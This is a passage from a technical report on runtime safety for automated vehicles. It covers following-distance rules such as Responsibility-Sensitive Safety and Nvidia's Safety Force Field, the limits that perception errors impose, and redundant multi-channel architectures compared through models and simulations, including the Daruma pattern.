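The formula describes a worst case in which the front car brakes as hard as expected while the rear car is still accelerating. Let both cars drive at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The rear car travels 10 meters during the response time at its original speed, plus 0.25 meters because it accelerates. It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 meters to brake from 21 m/s. The front car stops within 20² / 16 = 25 meters. The minimum gap is therefore

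10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 meters,

or about two seconds of driving.

The required gap depends heavily on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. If the assumed maximum is 4 m/s², a gap of 15 meters is enough, but the guarantee fails when the front car brakes harder. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 65 meters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that such caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to help set the values.

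When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate by at most a during the response time, and must then brake by at least b_r until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction. The rear car starts from a safe state, and each proper response leads back to a safe state or to a standstill without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalized the rule for braking and accelerating along a lane and used KeYmaera X, a program for machine-checked proofs, to prove the absence of collisions.

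A car can apply the rule to each neighboring vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. This keeps the computation small even in dense traffic.

In *AutoAgent0*, a version of this rule reduced the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6% but raised the average driving score, which also counts partial progress and penalties, from 66.7 to 69.5. This test understates what a binding rule could do. In the scene with the animals, the rule required braking, but the test setup kept the original plan because that plan had a higher overall score, and the car collided. Under Mobileye's rule, a planner could not override the required braking.

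### Nvidia's Safety Force Field

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee et al., 2019) describes Nvidia's alternative. Every road user has a safety procedure, which for a car usually means braking firmly while holding its course. The car's "claimed set" is the space it could occupy at each moment if it brakes at least as hard as this procedure requires, up to its hardest possible braking. When the claimed sets of two road users are about to overlap, each has to do at least as much to reduce the overlap as its safety procedure would. When one car follows another, this again means that the rear car has to keep its distance.

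The main difference is that the Safety Force Field treats braking and steering together. Nistér and colleagues argue that separate distances along and across the lane would prevent a car from edging diagonally into a congested lane, because it has to partly enter the lane before it is clear of the car behind. They also leave each manufacturer to add a margin for its own response time, whereas Mobileye includes response time in the formula.

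In *DRIVE Labs*, Ng describes the software as an independent supervisor that can veto and correct the main planner's decisions. Mobileye saw the work as similar to its own and, in *Innovation Requires Originality*, compared reading Nvidia's paper to looking in a mirror.

### A correct check on a wrong world model

The proofs behind both rules assume that the distances and speeds the rules receive are correct. In the example with the 40-meter minimum, suppose perception reports a gap of 45 meters when the gap is really 30. The rule passes the plan because 45 meters exceeds the minimum of 40.4. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the automated car responds after 0.5 seconds by braking at 4 m/s², it hits the front car at about 9 m/s, or 33 km/h. Braking at 8 m/s² would prevent this collision, but the rule does not guarantee that the car will brake that hard. If perception misses the front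 car, the rule has no gap to check.

A margin for measurement errors protects only against errors no larger than the margin. Nvidia's method uses the unfavorable end of each confidence interval, so for a gap of 45 ± 3 meters it would calculate with 42 meters. That still exceeds 40.4 meters, so the plan would pass. For larger errors, such as missed objects, Nistér and colleagues rely on several redundant perception systems. Nvidia's *Safety Force Field* documentation lists perceived obstacles around the car as one of the module's inputs, so a single installation has the same limitation as Mobileye's rule.

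In general, a safety check that uses the planner's world model can find bad plans but not errors in that world model, as Hanselaar and colleagues point out. They add that when such a check rejects a plan, the channel may have no clear fallback.

The experiments in *AutoAgent0* indicate roughly how much the quality of the world model matters. The system tests each planned trajectory for collisions and other violations. It can also correct the list of detected objects by comparing camera and lidar data. If no plan passes these tests, a language model can choose a recovery maneuver, such as reversing or driving around an obstacle. The researchers added these parts one after another to the same driving program.

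| Version | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving program alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With the trajectory check | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With corrected detections as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery maneuvers as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| Complete system with true positions from the simulator | 0.110 | 90.3% |

The check alone prevented most collisions, but fewer routes succeeded because, when its plan failed, the car could only brake. Correcting the detections nearly halved the remaining collisions and greatly increased the number of successful routes. Recovery maneuvers got the car past obstacles but increased collisions, and choosing a maneuver took seconds. The complete system succeeded more often when the simulator supplied the true positions, so perception errors still caused some of its failures.

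The trajectory check in these tests used a separate object detector, not the driving program's own perception, so the design is already partway to a second channel. Another way to gain some independence is to process the same raw sensor data with a much simpler algorithm. Bansal and colleagues describe a check that groups lidar points into obstacles without a neural network. Geometry guarantees that it finds an obstacle of height y at distance x if

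y ≥ k x + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 meters, for example, the check would find a child 1 meter tall at up to 80 meters. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² after half a second could then drive at up to about 23 m/s and still stop in time.

This check tests only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is or where it will go. The earlier version could only stop the car, which could interrupt a journey even when the neural network had made no mistake. The new version first sends the violated limits back to the planner and stops the car only if the revised plan also fails. The guarantee assumes that the lidar works within its specified conditions, so it may not hold in thick fog.

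### Restricting the operational design domain

If a channel cannot handle a triggering condition, the operator can keep the car away from it, for example by excluding snow, night driving or freeways. A lower speed limit can also help. With the braking values used above, a car traveling at 20 m/s needs 65 meters to stop for a stationary obstacle, but only 20 meters at 10 m/s. A channel that reliably detects pedestrians only up to 30 meters away could therefore be safe at 10 m/s but not at 20 m/s. Hanselaar and colleagues consider designs with one world model and no backup planner better suited to slow vehicles in controlled surroundings.

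The operator can easily enforce restrictions on roads by removing those roads from the route planner. But weather can change during a trip, so the car has to recognize when it is leaving its domain. It can fail to do so, and Fu and colleagues list wrong weather classification as one of 16 output insufficiencies.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents a Bayesian network that combines current operating conditions with the uncertainty of the data and of the detector. The network estimates how well the detector is likely to perform and how much that estimate could vary. The researchers demonstrated it on object detection for automated valet parking. It includes only conditions that engineers identified in advance as critical, so it may not recognize an unfamiliar one.

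Every restriction also makes the car less useful, and an operator has to decide when to lift it. For example, Waymo's suspension of freeway trips in November 2026 removed the risk posed by closed freeway lanes, but passengers lost the freeway service.

### What design-time work leaves behind

All the measures so far act while the car is driving, but ISO 21448 also requires developers to reduce insufficiencies beforehand. Patel and colleagues explain that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers analyze the known hazardous scenarios, improve the system and test it again until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios and put those they find through the same process.

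This works well for a specific, repeatable problem. If tests show that a detector draws boxes that are too small around pedestrians, engineers can retrain it and measure the improvement. But the retrained detector may have other weaknesses. Hanselaar and colleagues discuss a study that improved a pedestrian detector this way, and they note that the study's first figure shows a partly hidden pedestrian the updated detector missed.

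Unknown insufficiencies remain mainly because there are so many rare situations. Suppose there are 100,000 of them, and a car encounters each one on average once in 10 million kilometers. Each situation is negligible on its own, but the car meets one about every 100 kilometers. After a million kilometers of testing, the chance that a given situation has not yet occurred is e^(−0.1), or 90%, so about 90,000 are still unknown. After 10 million kilometers, about 37,000 would still be unknown, and although most of these may be harmless, the developers cannot tell which ones are not.

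Road testing has the same statistical limit as random fault injection. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to support a claim of no more than one fatality per billion hours. A change to the planning software could introduce a new error, so the test would have to start over. Simulation is faster, but it can miss situations its programmers did not think of.

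Mathematical verification can cover every case within a model, as the following-distance proof does. Hanselaar and colleagues doubt that it can cover a complete automated driving system, because the computation becomes too large and nobody has a precise mathematical description of everything the perception system may encounter. Traffic also changes after the design is finished. A detector developed before electric scooters became common may misjudge their speed today, even if it performed well in all its original tests.

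## Choosing a redundant architecture

Even a carefully developed channel has undiscovered insufficiencies, and its computer can fail. Extra channels can help with both problems, but how much depends on how the car combines them. The main designs react differently when a channel stops sending output (a silent failure), when it sends wrong output because something has failed (an erratic failure), and when it sends wrong output although everything works as built (an insufficiency).

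Aircraft have long carried redundant computers, but those designs are too expensive for car makers to copy directly. Cars also need less redundancy. Schorn (2021) argues in *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs* that a car has to tolerate only single faults, because it can usually reach a safe state faster and more easily than an aircraft.

### Two computers and a third on call

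Identical copies are enough to reveal a random hardware fault. Stoffel (2025), in *On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a design in which two computers run the same driving program. After every step, each computer reduces its result to a hash, a short number that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the result changes. The computers exchange their hashes and release the result only if the hashes match. If they differ, the following happens:

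1. A third computer, which has the same program loaded but idle, fetches the input data of the disputed step and repeats the calculation.
2. Its hash matches one of the other two, which identifies the faulty computer.
3. The system shuts down the faulty copy of the program, and the third computer takes its place.
4. The faulty copy restarts and takes its job back, and the third computer returns to standby.

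A computer that fails silently sends no hash, so the other computer needs a time limit after which it treats a missing hash as a fault.

One standby computer can serve many pairs, so a driving system that fills 10 computers would need 21 with this design, compared with 30 with ordinary triple redundancy. But handling a fault took up to 3.2 seconds in tests on a bench and in a heavy truck, and a truck at 80 km/h travels 71 meters in that time. The system also cannot handle a second fault until the faulty copy has restarted.

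Because the two computers are identical copies, comparing their outputs does not reveal insufficiencies. Giving them different software would not solve this, because two different programs almost never compute trajectories that match to the last bit. Their hashes would differ at nearly every step.

Stoffel relies on decomposition, a rule in ISO 26262 that lets a manufacturer split a requirement of the strictest grade, D, between two parts that each meet only grade B. Manufacturers need this rule because chips powerful enough for driving software reach only grade B against random hardware faults. The split is valid only if the parts are independent. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024* (2024), a preview of a talk on an industry report about such architectures, calls sufficient independence a key challenge.

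Because the grades concern only malfunctions, two channels of grade B can still both be poor at detecting pedestrians in fog.

### Voting among different channels

Triple modular redundancy uses three complete channels and a voter as the arbiter. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version for a Level 4 highway pilot, which has to handle emergencies without a human driver. The three channels run different software, so a single bug is less likely to affect them all. Two identical voters work in parallel in case one fails. The voting is inexact, meaning two trajectories count as equal if they are similar enough.

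If one channel falls silent, the other two can still form a majority. If two fall silent, the voters pass on whatever the last one sends. The voters ignore a single erratic channel as long as the other two agree. When no two channels agree, the voters start a stored minimal risk maneuver, such as a controlled deceleration to a standstill. The design is still dangerous if two erratic channels agree on a wrong trajectory or if the last remaining channel is erratic.

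Voting handles an insufficiency well if only one channel has it, but if two channels miss the same pedestrian, they outvote the one that detected the pedestrian.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, use an illustrative example to show how much voting can achieve. A car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. A sensor without a miss in 1,000 trials is not necessarily perfect, so the calculation uses the slightly pessimistic probabilities 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is then

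p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1 in 91,000. Supporting the same figure by testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters.

The formula assumes that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that 1 pedestrian in 10,000 is undetectable to two of the sensors at once, perhaps because of heavy snow. These cases alone would cause nine times as many failures as the formula predicts.

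### Why correct channels disagree

Channels can easily vote on whether to brake for a pedestrian, but voting on trajectories is much harder because many trajectories can be correct. For example, plans to pass a stopped van on the left and on the right may both be safe, but their average leads into the van. Similarly, one channel may brake early and gently for a red light while another brakes later and more firmly, though both would stop at the line.

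Small differences in timing have a similar effect. At 20 m/s, if one channel uses a camera image 50 milliseconds older than the other's, it places the car a meter further back. Different detectors also draw slightly different boxes around the same cyclist, so the planners leave different amounts of room.

A tolerance can absorb small differences, but its size is hard to choose. Suppose the voter accepts differences of up to 0.5 meters, and three channels plan paths 0, 0.4 and 0.8 meters left of the lane's center. The middle plan agrees with both of the others, but those two do not agree with each other, so the voter needs an extra rule to decide whether this is a majority. A tolerance of 1 meter would solve the problem here, but it would also treat a trajectory that clears a cyclist by 0.8 meters as equal to one that hits the cyclist.

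Comparing world models has the same weakness. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Hanselaar et al., 2019) examines a design that checks the planned trajectory for danger and tests whether two channels perceive the same surroundings. The second test can expose an error before it becomes dangerous. But different perception systems constantly differ in insignificant details, and any of these differences could stop the car.

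The alternative is to check whether a trajectory is safe rather than whether it resembles another one. Fu and colleagues describe a geometric check that overlays the channels' current and predicted states to look for collisions and departures from the road. The car can then continue its journey when its channels produce different but safe trajectories.

### Checking a trajectory instead of comparing it

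The simplest pattern of this kind is the monitor-actuator pattern with one world model. The motion planner proposes a trajectory, and a safety test checks it against the channel's own world model. The test either passes the trajectory on or sends the planner a counterexample, such as a predicted collision, so the planner can try again. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the Safety Force Field, the two safety rules from the previous section, follow this pattern.

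The test can stop an erratic planner but not a plan based on a wrong world model, as the previous section explained. If the planner stops producing output, the car has no other planner to use.

#### A separate safety world model

A second version gives the safety test its own world model and adds a fallback planner, which is often only an emergency brake. Developers usually keep this safety channel simple so they can be more confident that it works. The fallback planner can take over if the main channel fails silently or proposes a dangerous trajectory. The design can also handle a pedestrian the main channel has missed, if the safety channel's world model contains the pedestrian.

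The safety channel can itself create hazards. If it reports an object that isn't there, the car brakes hard unnecessarily. If it stops producing output, the car drives on unchecked unless another component detects the failure. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) addresses this with several layers of monitoring, which keep the car operational even when the monitor is faulty.

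*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a current example, built into an experimental vehicle in Munich. The main system uses a roof-mounted lidar, a camera and radar. The monitor has its own lidar low on the front of the car and its own small computer, and it can apply the brakes. It uses the planned path and current speed to compute the strip of road the car would cover before stopping, and it reacts to relevant objects inside that strip. It is a last resort for sudden hazards that the main system cannot process in time. But the monitor gets the planned path from the main system, so a wrong path could make it check the wrong strip of road.

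#### Fused free space

With fused free space, the motion planner may use only the parts of the road that both world models mark as free. If the main world model misses a pedestrian but the safety world model detects them, the pedestrian's position counts as occupied, and the planner can plan a path around it without an emergency stop. It can avoid a ghost object in the same way.

Using two world models makes the car drive more cautiously, because a false obstacle in either one reduces the space it can drive in. Hanselaar and colleagues also warn that the two perception systems may become intertwined during development, which would make them less independent. If the planner fails silently or plans a dangerous trajectory, the car still has to switch to a simple fallback and stop. If one world model stops producing output, the planner can no longer confirm that any part of the road is free.

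#### Three world models under distance rules

In 2018, Mobileye proposed "True Redundancy", a design with three world models. As Hanselaar and colleagues describe it, two additional perception systems work in parallel with the main one, and all three check the planner's commands against Mobileye's minimum distances. If any of them finds a violation, the rules require the car to brake or make a limited sideways movement.

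This is safer than a vote when sensors miss an object, because one correct world model is enough to make the car brake. With the probabilities from the pedestrian example, all three sensors would miss the same pedestrian about 6 times in a billion, again assuming independence. But the car would also brake for a ghost object in any one of the three world models.

The design also depends on a single motion planner. A later description suggests that each safety channel could drive the car alone after a fault. But Hanselaar and colleagues conclude from Mobileye's account that such a channel would probably send its world model to the same planner, so the channel could not help if that planner failed.

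#### A comparison in simulation

Hanselaar and colleagues tested these designs in simulated traffic at 29 to 90 km/h. In one set of runs, the main world model missed a pedestrian in the lane or an oncoming vehicle at a junction. In another, two world models missed the same object. In a third, the second world model falsely reported a pedestrian in the lane. A journey counted as completed if the car reached its goal in a reasonable time.

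| Design | Collisions, one world model misses the object | Journeys completed in these runs | Collisions, two world models miss it | Journeys completed despite a ghost pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel without checks | 100% | 0% | – | – |
| Separate safety world model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fused free space | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three world models | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

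All the checks prevented collisions when only one world model was wrong, but the cars then behaved differently. The design with three world models avoided the pedestrian in the lane but stayed behind them because it had no second planner to find a way around. In response to the ghost pedestrian, it braked at 8 m/s², as did the design with one safety world model. The car with fused free space braked at only 0.6 m/s².

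When two of the three world models were wrong, the safety record was perfect because the simulation always left the third one intact. The safety world models were also as capable as the main one. In a real car they would probably be simpler and miss more.

### Doer, checker and fallback

Because an emergency brake is a crude fallback on a highway, the next three designs replace it with a channel that runs all the time and can steer the car to a safe stop. In this pattern, called doer/checker/fallback, the doer drives, the checker approves or rejects its trajectories, and the fallback takes over after a rejection. According to Fraunhofer, the industry report rated such architectures the most suitable because they keep the system available and make it easier to split safety requirements.

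**Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback** has one checker for both driving channels, the doer and the fallback. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* presents this design, which the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz proposed. The checker tests both channels' trajectories against its own world model. It also verifies that it and the arbiter have received the same data, since a faulty channel might send a safe trajectory to the checker and a dangerous one to the arbiter.

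**Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback** gives each driving channel its own checker. The doer and its checker form the primary layer, and the fallback and its checker form a second layer.

**AD-EYE** has a main channel and a second channel with two separate halves. One half uses simplified perception to set a "permissive envelope", the limits within which the main channel may drive. The other half plans the emergency stop along paths that engineers validated in advance, but no checker examines its output.

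In all three designs, the arbiter consists of two identical, simple units. If both fail, or if no acceptable trajectory remains, the car executes a stored maneuver, as in the voting design.

| Design | Reaction to a silent failure | Reaction to an erratic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Channel-wise | If a driving channel fails, the other one stops the car. If the checker fails, the car uses the stored maneuver. | The checker rejects the trajectory and the other channel stops the car. An erratic checker may approve a dangerous trajectory or reject a safe one. |
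| Layer-wise | If the primary layer fails, the fallback stops the car. If the fallback layer fails, the car drives on without a backup. | The checker rejects the doer's trajectory and the fallback stops the car. An erratic checker can make the same two mistakes. |
| AD-EYE | If a driving channel fails, the other one stops the car. If the monitoring half fails, the car uses the stored maneuver. | The fallback takes over when the main channel leaves the envelope. An erratic fallback can go unnoticed until the car needs it. |

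These designs treat an insufficiency in the doer much like an erratic failure. If the doer misses a pedestrian, the checker can reject the trajectory, but only if its own information includes the pedestrian. The fallback must also detect the pedestrian, or its emergency stop could cause a collision with them.

TTTech Auto reports that it simulated every possible combination of failures in a model of the channel-wise design and found the design safe. Such an analysis can show that a failure in one part does not bring down the whole system, but it cannot measure how often the checker would miss a pedestrian in fog.

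In all of these designs, the journey ends once the fallback has taken over. Designs such as Daruma and the Safety Shell can instead let another channel continue the journey.

### Safety against continued operation

Drago and colleagues compared voting, the two doer/checker/fallback designs and AD-EYE in a single model, a stochastic activity network, which is a diagram of component states with random transitions between them. A solver uses the network to calculate the probability that, after a given time, a system is still working, has stopped safely or has ended in an unsafe state.

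The baseline uses the following assumptions:

- Complex parts, such as channels and checkers, fail at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, or once in 100,000 hours on average. Simple parts, such as voters, fail at a tenth of that rate.
- Of the failures in complex parts, 87.5% occur independently and the rest have a common cause. A failed complex part is erratic in 30% of cases and silent in the others.
- The stored maneuver brings the car to a safe stop in 85% of cases.
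- In the voting design, correct channels disagree 10^-4, 10^-5 or 10^-6 times per hour.

Over missions of up to 35,000 hours, the layer-wise design was the least likely to end in an unsafe state. The channel-wise design came next, although voting with the lowest rate of disagreement was safer at first. AD-EYE was less safe than both, followed by voting with a medium and then a high rate of disagreement.

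The ranking for continued operation was quite different. Voting lasted longest when disagreement was rare or moderate, because two good channels can continue without the third. The layer-wise design came second, followed by AD-EYE and the channel-wise design. Voting with frequent disagreement did worst on this measure too.

The channel-wise design stops the car after any single failure, so the car seldom drives in a weakened state. The layer-wise design lets the car keep driving after its fallback layer fails. This keeps the car in service longer but leaves it exposed to the next failure, so the design's safety declined more steeply over time.

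#### What frequent disagreement costs

A short calculation shows why voting can do so badly even if no part fails. At 10^-4 disagreements per hour, the share of systems that experience at least one within 5,000 hours is

1 − e^(−0.0001 × 5,000) = 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%.

If each disagreement triggers the stored maneuver, and the maneuver fails in 15% of cases, then

0.39 × 0.15 ≈ 6%

of the systems end in an unsafe state. At 10^-6 disagreements per hour, the same calculation gives less than 0.1%. After 35,000 hours at the high rate, 97% of the systems have met a disagreement and about 15% have ended unsafely. The increase then levels off because hardly any cars are still driving.

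Even the high rate means only one disagreement in 10,000 hours of driving. Channels with different planners might disagree far more often, perhaps several times on one city trip. A practical voter would therefore have to wait for the next trajectories or check whether the differences matter, instead of stopping the car at the first disagreement.

#### A different winner in the long run

Drago and colleagues also calculated how often each system would end safely if it ran until it stopped working. AD-EYE did so most often, followed closely by the channel-wise design. On this measure, the layer-wise design dropped to about the level of voting with rare disagreement.

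The long-run figure measures how likely a system is to end safely and ignores how soon it ends, so a design that stops early but usually safely ranks well. The mission figure is more useful to an operator who plans to replace or overhaul the cars after a certain time.

The channel-wise design and AD-EYE stayed in operation longer when more of the failures were assumed to be erratic. In AD-EYE, this is partly because the car keeps driving with an undetected broken fallback, so the longer operation can be misread as an advantage.

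Similarly, all the designs lasted longer when more failures had a common cause. One shared event then replaces several separate ones, so the first failure tends to come later. This is not a reason to make channels more alike, because a shared insufficiency can make a checker approve a trajectory it should reject.

The success rate of the stored maneuver had the greatest effect on AD-EYE and the channel-wise design, because both use it often. A manufacturer that chooses either should probably put much of its effort into making that maneuver reliable.

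#### Limits of the model

The model does not include repairs. A private car driven for an hour a day would take 96 years to reach 35,000 hours, and a robotaxi driven for 16 hours a day would take six. A workshop would repair a broken fallback layer long before then. The chance that the main channel also fails is about 0.01% if the car reaches the workshop after 10 more hours of driving, compared with about 5% if it drives for 5,000 hours without a repair. Prompt repairs would therefore remove much of the layer-wise design's long-run disadvantage.

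Drago and colleagues gave the complex parts of every design the same failure rate because they lacked better data. A simple checker may well fail less often than a complete driving channel, which would favor the designs that use a checker. They also assumed constant failure rates, which ignores aging. The results apply to a highway pilot, and nobody has compared them with data from real cars.

The model's most important gap for this report is that it covers failures but not functional insufficiencies. In the model, a failed part stays failed, but a channel with a functional insufficiency may miss a pedestrian for two seconds, work correctly for a week and then miss another in similar light. A design that ends the journey after every such error would stop far more often than the model predicts.

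Two of the five researchers work at TTTech Auto, which promotes the channel-wise design. The results do not obviously favor the company, since over the mission the layer-wise design was safer and stayed in operation longer.

### What companies have chosen

Werling and colleagues describe the safety framework behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in highway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. BMW combines redundant sensor channels with a statistical estimate of the remaining risk. When its engineers assess a hazard such as unnecessary braking, they at first treat a flipped bit, a software bug and a misclassified object alike, because the consequence on the road is the same. They separate the causes when they choose countermeasures. The finished system must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do, with an additional safety margin.

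An earlier BMW design shows that not every part needs a duplicate. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes two channels that can each steer and brake the car, while only the main channel controls the engine. A car can still come to a safe stop without engine power, but not without brakes or steering.

Other companies have published less about how they resolve disagreements between channels. *Argus* (2025) reports that Waymo uses redundant hardware that takes over immediately after a fault. This is a good response to a silent failure, but it doesn't determine what the car does when two working channels disagree. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* had already noted that safety reports from Waymo and General Motors described duplicated critical systems and diverse designs, but gave little detail on how the companies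 resolve inconsistencies between duplicated channels.

Mobileye's published design puts most of its diversity into perception. This makes sense if missed objects are a major problem, but it offers less protection against a failure of the shared planner.

The right choice also depends on where the car drives. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) proposes first working out what a car must still be able to do in its operational design domain after each fault, then comparing the costs of architectures that meet those requirements. In a traffic jam, stopping in the lane may be an acceptable response to a fault, and a simple fallback may be enough. On a fast-moving freeway, the car may have to reach the shoulder or the next exit, which requires a fallback that can perceive the traffic and change lanes.

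## Keeping intra-channel mitigation when channels check one another

A manufacturer that puts several channels into one car can keep each channel's existing protective measures, such as error-correcting memory, sensor fusion and minimum-distance rules. But each channel now has to publish its world model as well as its trajectory. The car also needs new components above the channels that use both outputs to compare the channels and decide which one drives.

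The Daruma architectural pattern divides the work this way. Fu and colleagues presented it at a vehicle safety conference in Yokohama in April 2023. They write that a manufacturer can use measures such as sensor fusion and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety "as is" inside a Daruma channel. This is true of the interfaces, since the pattern doesn't require a channel to work differently, but mitigation within a channel and mitigation between channels may still interfere with each other.

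### How Daruma selects a channel

1. Each channel builds its world model and plans a trajectory, using its own sensor fusion and safety rules, as if it were the only channel in the car.
2. Each channel publishes its world model, the predicted movements of other road users, its trajectory and its assessment of the traffic rules. Many test cars already compute most of this for the passenger display.
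3. The cross-channel analysis tests every trajectory against every world model. With three channels, this makes nine tests. Each one gives the risk of a collision, of leaving the road or of losing control as a function of future time.
4. A component called safety fusion combines these results with the alarms from the fault monitors and with a check of the operational design domain. It gives each channel one safety score.
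5. The arbiter selects a channel that is safe enough, taking comfort and efficiency into account, and passes its commands to the actuators.

Three of the nine tests compare a trajectory with its own channel's world model, which a distance rule inside the channel already does. The other six are new and compare a trajectory with another channel's world model. Four channels would require 12 of these new tests, so the computation grows faster than the number of channels.

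The published traffic rules matter when two plans are both free of collisions. If one channel plans to stop and reports a red light while a second plans to accelerate, safety fusion can give the second a low score, even though accelerating looks better for availability.

Fu and colleagues do not specify the calculations. The cross-channel analysis could rely on the geometric overlay from the previous section, compute collision risks, or use a neural network trained on the channels' outputs. Safety fusion could follow a decision tree, add up weighted numbers, or mark each channel 1 or 0. A manufacturer whose arbiter cannot take such scores could still use them as a separate safety monitor. Daruma specifies which information goes where, but its safety depends on calculations that each manufacturer has yet to choose.

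### A child that two channels miss

Fu and colleagues illustrate the analysis with a child crossing the street in front of a car that has three channels, labeled red, green and blue. The red channel plans to stop, and the other two plan to drive straight on. If only the red channel has detected the child, the nine tests give the following results.

| Trajectory | Red world model (child) | Green world model (no child) | Blue world model (no child) |
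|---|---|---|---|
| Red: stop | safe | safe | safe |
| Green: drive on | collision | safe | safe |
| Blue: drive on | collision | safe | safe |

A vote on the trajectories goes two to one for driving on. Voting on the world models also fails, because green and blue agree that the street is empty. But only the red trajectory passes every test in the table.

(The paper contradicts itself about the blue channel, which detects the child in one passage and misses the child in another. If blue does detect the child, its trajectory also fails in its own world model. The vote on trajectories still goes wrong, since two of the three plans are to drive on.)

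The green channel also misses a vehicle behind the car, so only the red and blue world models can show whether a sudden stop would cause a rear-end collision. Blue provides this information even though it is wrong about the child in this version.

The right choice depends on how safety fusion combines the results in a row of the table. Green's plan fails one test in three. If safety fusion took the average and accepted any plan that failed fewer than half of its tests, it would accept Green's plan and repeat the majority's mistake. If it uses the worst result in each row, the child is safe, but a single ghost object can block every trajectory that leads through it, because the table would look the same if the red channel had detected a child who wasn't there.

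Comparing the channels over time can help tell the two cases apart. Fu and colleagues suggest a credit system in which confidence in a match between channels grows when the match recurs several times in a row. This suits ghost objects that flicker, but not a child who steps out from behind a parked van, because there is no time for repeated matches.

All the trajectories may also fail. Hanselaar and colleagues simulated such a case with the Safety Shell, a related design that also tests all trajectories against all world models. One channel missed a pedestrian in the car's lane, the other missed a vehicle in the next lane, and each detected what the other missed. The first channel's plan would have endangered the pedestrian, and driving around the pedestrian immediately would have endangered the other vehicle. The two-channel system braked hard, let the vehicle pass, and then followed the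 second channel's plan around the pedestrian.

Hanselaar and colleagues warn that in crowded scenes, where there are many objects in many world models, the tests may reject nearly everything and leave the car unable to move. They suggest weighting each object by the system's confidence in it, possibly with help from a remote operator once the car has stopped, but they have not studied this.

### Three driving programs at one crossroads

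Daruma relies on the hypothesis that, at times, some channels have an insufficiency while others do not. Fu and colleagues tested this in the LG SVL driving simulator with three programs: Apollo 5.0, designed for city streets; OpenPilot, designed for highways; and a parking demonstration of Autoware.Auto.

The test was open-loop, so the programs received sensor data but did not control the car. A script drove it straight across an intersection with a fixed throttle. Ten scenarios had random cross traffic, and one had a vehicle ahead that turned left. The weather was clear and all the traffic lights were green. The researchers ran the programs one after another because running them together would have taken too much hardware and engineering. They fixed the random numbers that generated the traffic, so each program encountered the same vehicles moving the same way.

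They found 42 output insufficiencies.

| Output insufficiency | Apollo | Autoware.Auto | OpenPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Ghost object | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong position, orientation or size | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong class | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong drivable area | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong predicted path | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong position of the car itself | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 24 |

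The totals should not be used to rank the programs. Only Apollo displayed its predictions, so observers could not find wrong predictions in the others. OpenPilot missed 17 objects, even though the researchers counted only those in the car's path and within the camera's view. It ran without its radar, using only a camera, in a kind of traffic it was not built for. Apollo's sensing was also limited, since the documented simulator setup used only its lidar to detect objects.

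Apollo would have been the best choice most of the time, but Fu and colleagues describe three cases in which it was wrong and another program was not. In the first, Apollo detected the cyclist from the earlier section too late, while Autoware.Auto did so in time. In the second, Apollo overestimated the size of the vehicle ahead, which could have made the car brake or swerve for no reason, while Autoware.Auto got the size right. In the third, Apollo wrongly predicted that an oncoming truck would cross the car's path. This case is weaker evidence because the other two programs displayed no predictions.

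The hypothesis is only that such moments exist, so two good cases are enough to confirm it. A manufacturer would need to know how often all the channels are wrong at the same moment, which cannot be worked out from the separate counts. For example, two programs that each miss four objects might miss the same four or eight different ones.

The experiment also left out Daruma itself, including its nine tests, safety score and channel switching. Because none of the programs steered, the experiment could not show whether the better-informed program would have driven well. In the cyclist example, Autoware.Auto's world model would have exposed the danger in any Apollo plan that ignored the cyclist. But Autoware.Auto was built for parking, and switching to it in the middle of an intersection could create a new danger. A channel may be useful for checking in places where it should not drive, so the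 check of the operational design domain has to treat checking and driving separately.

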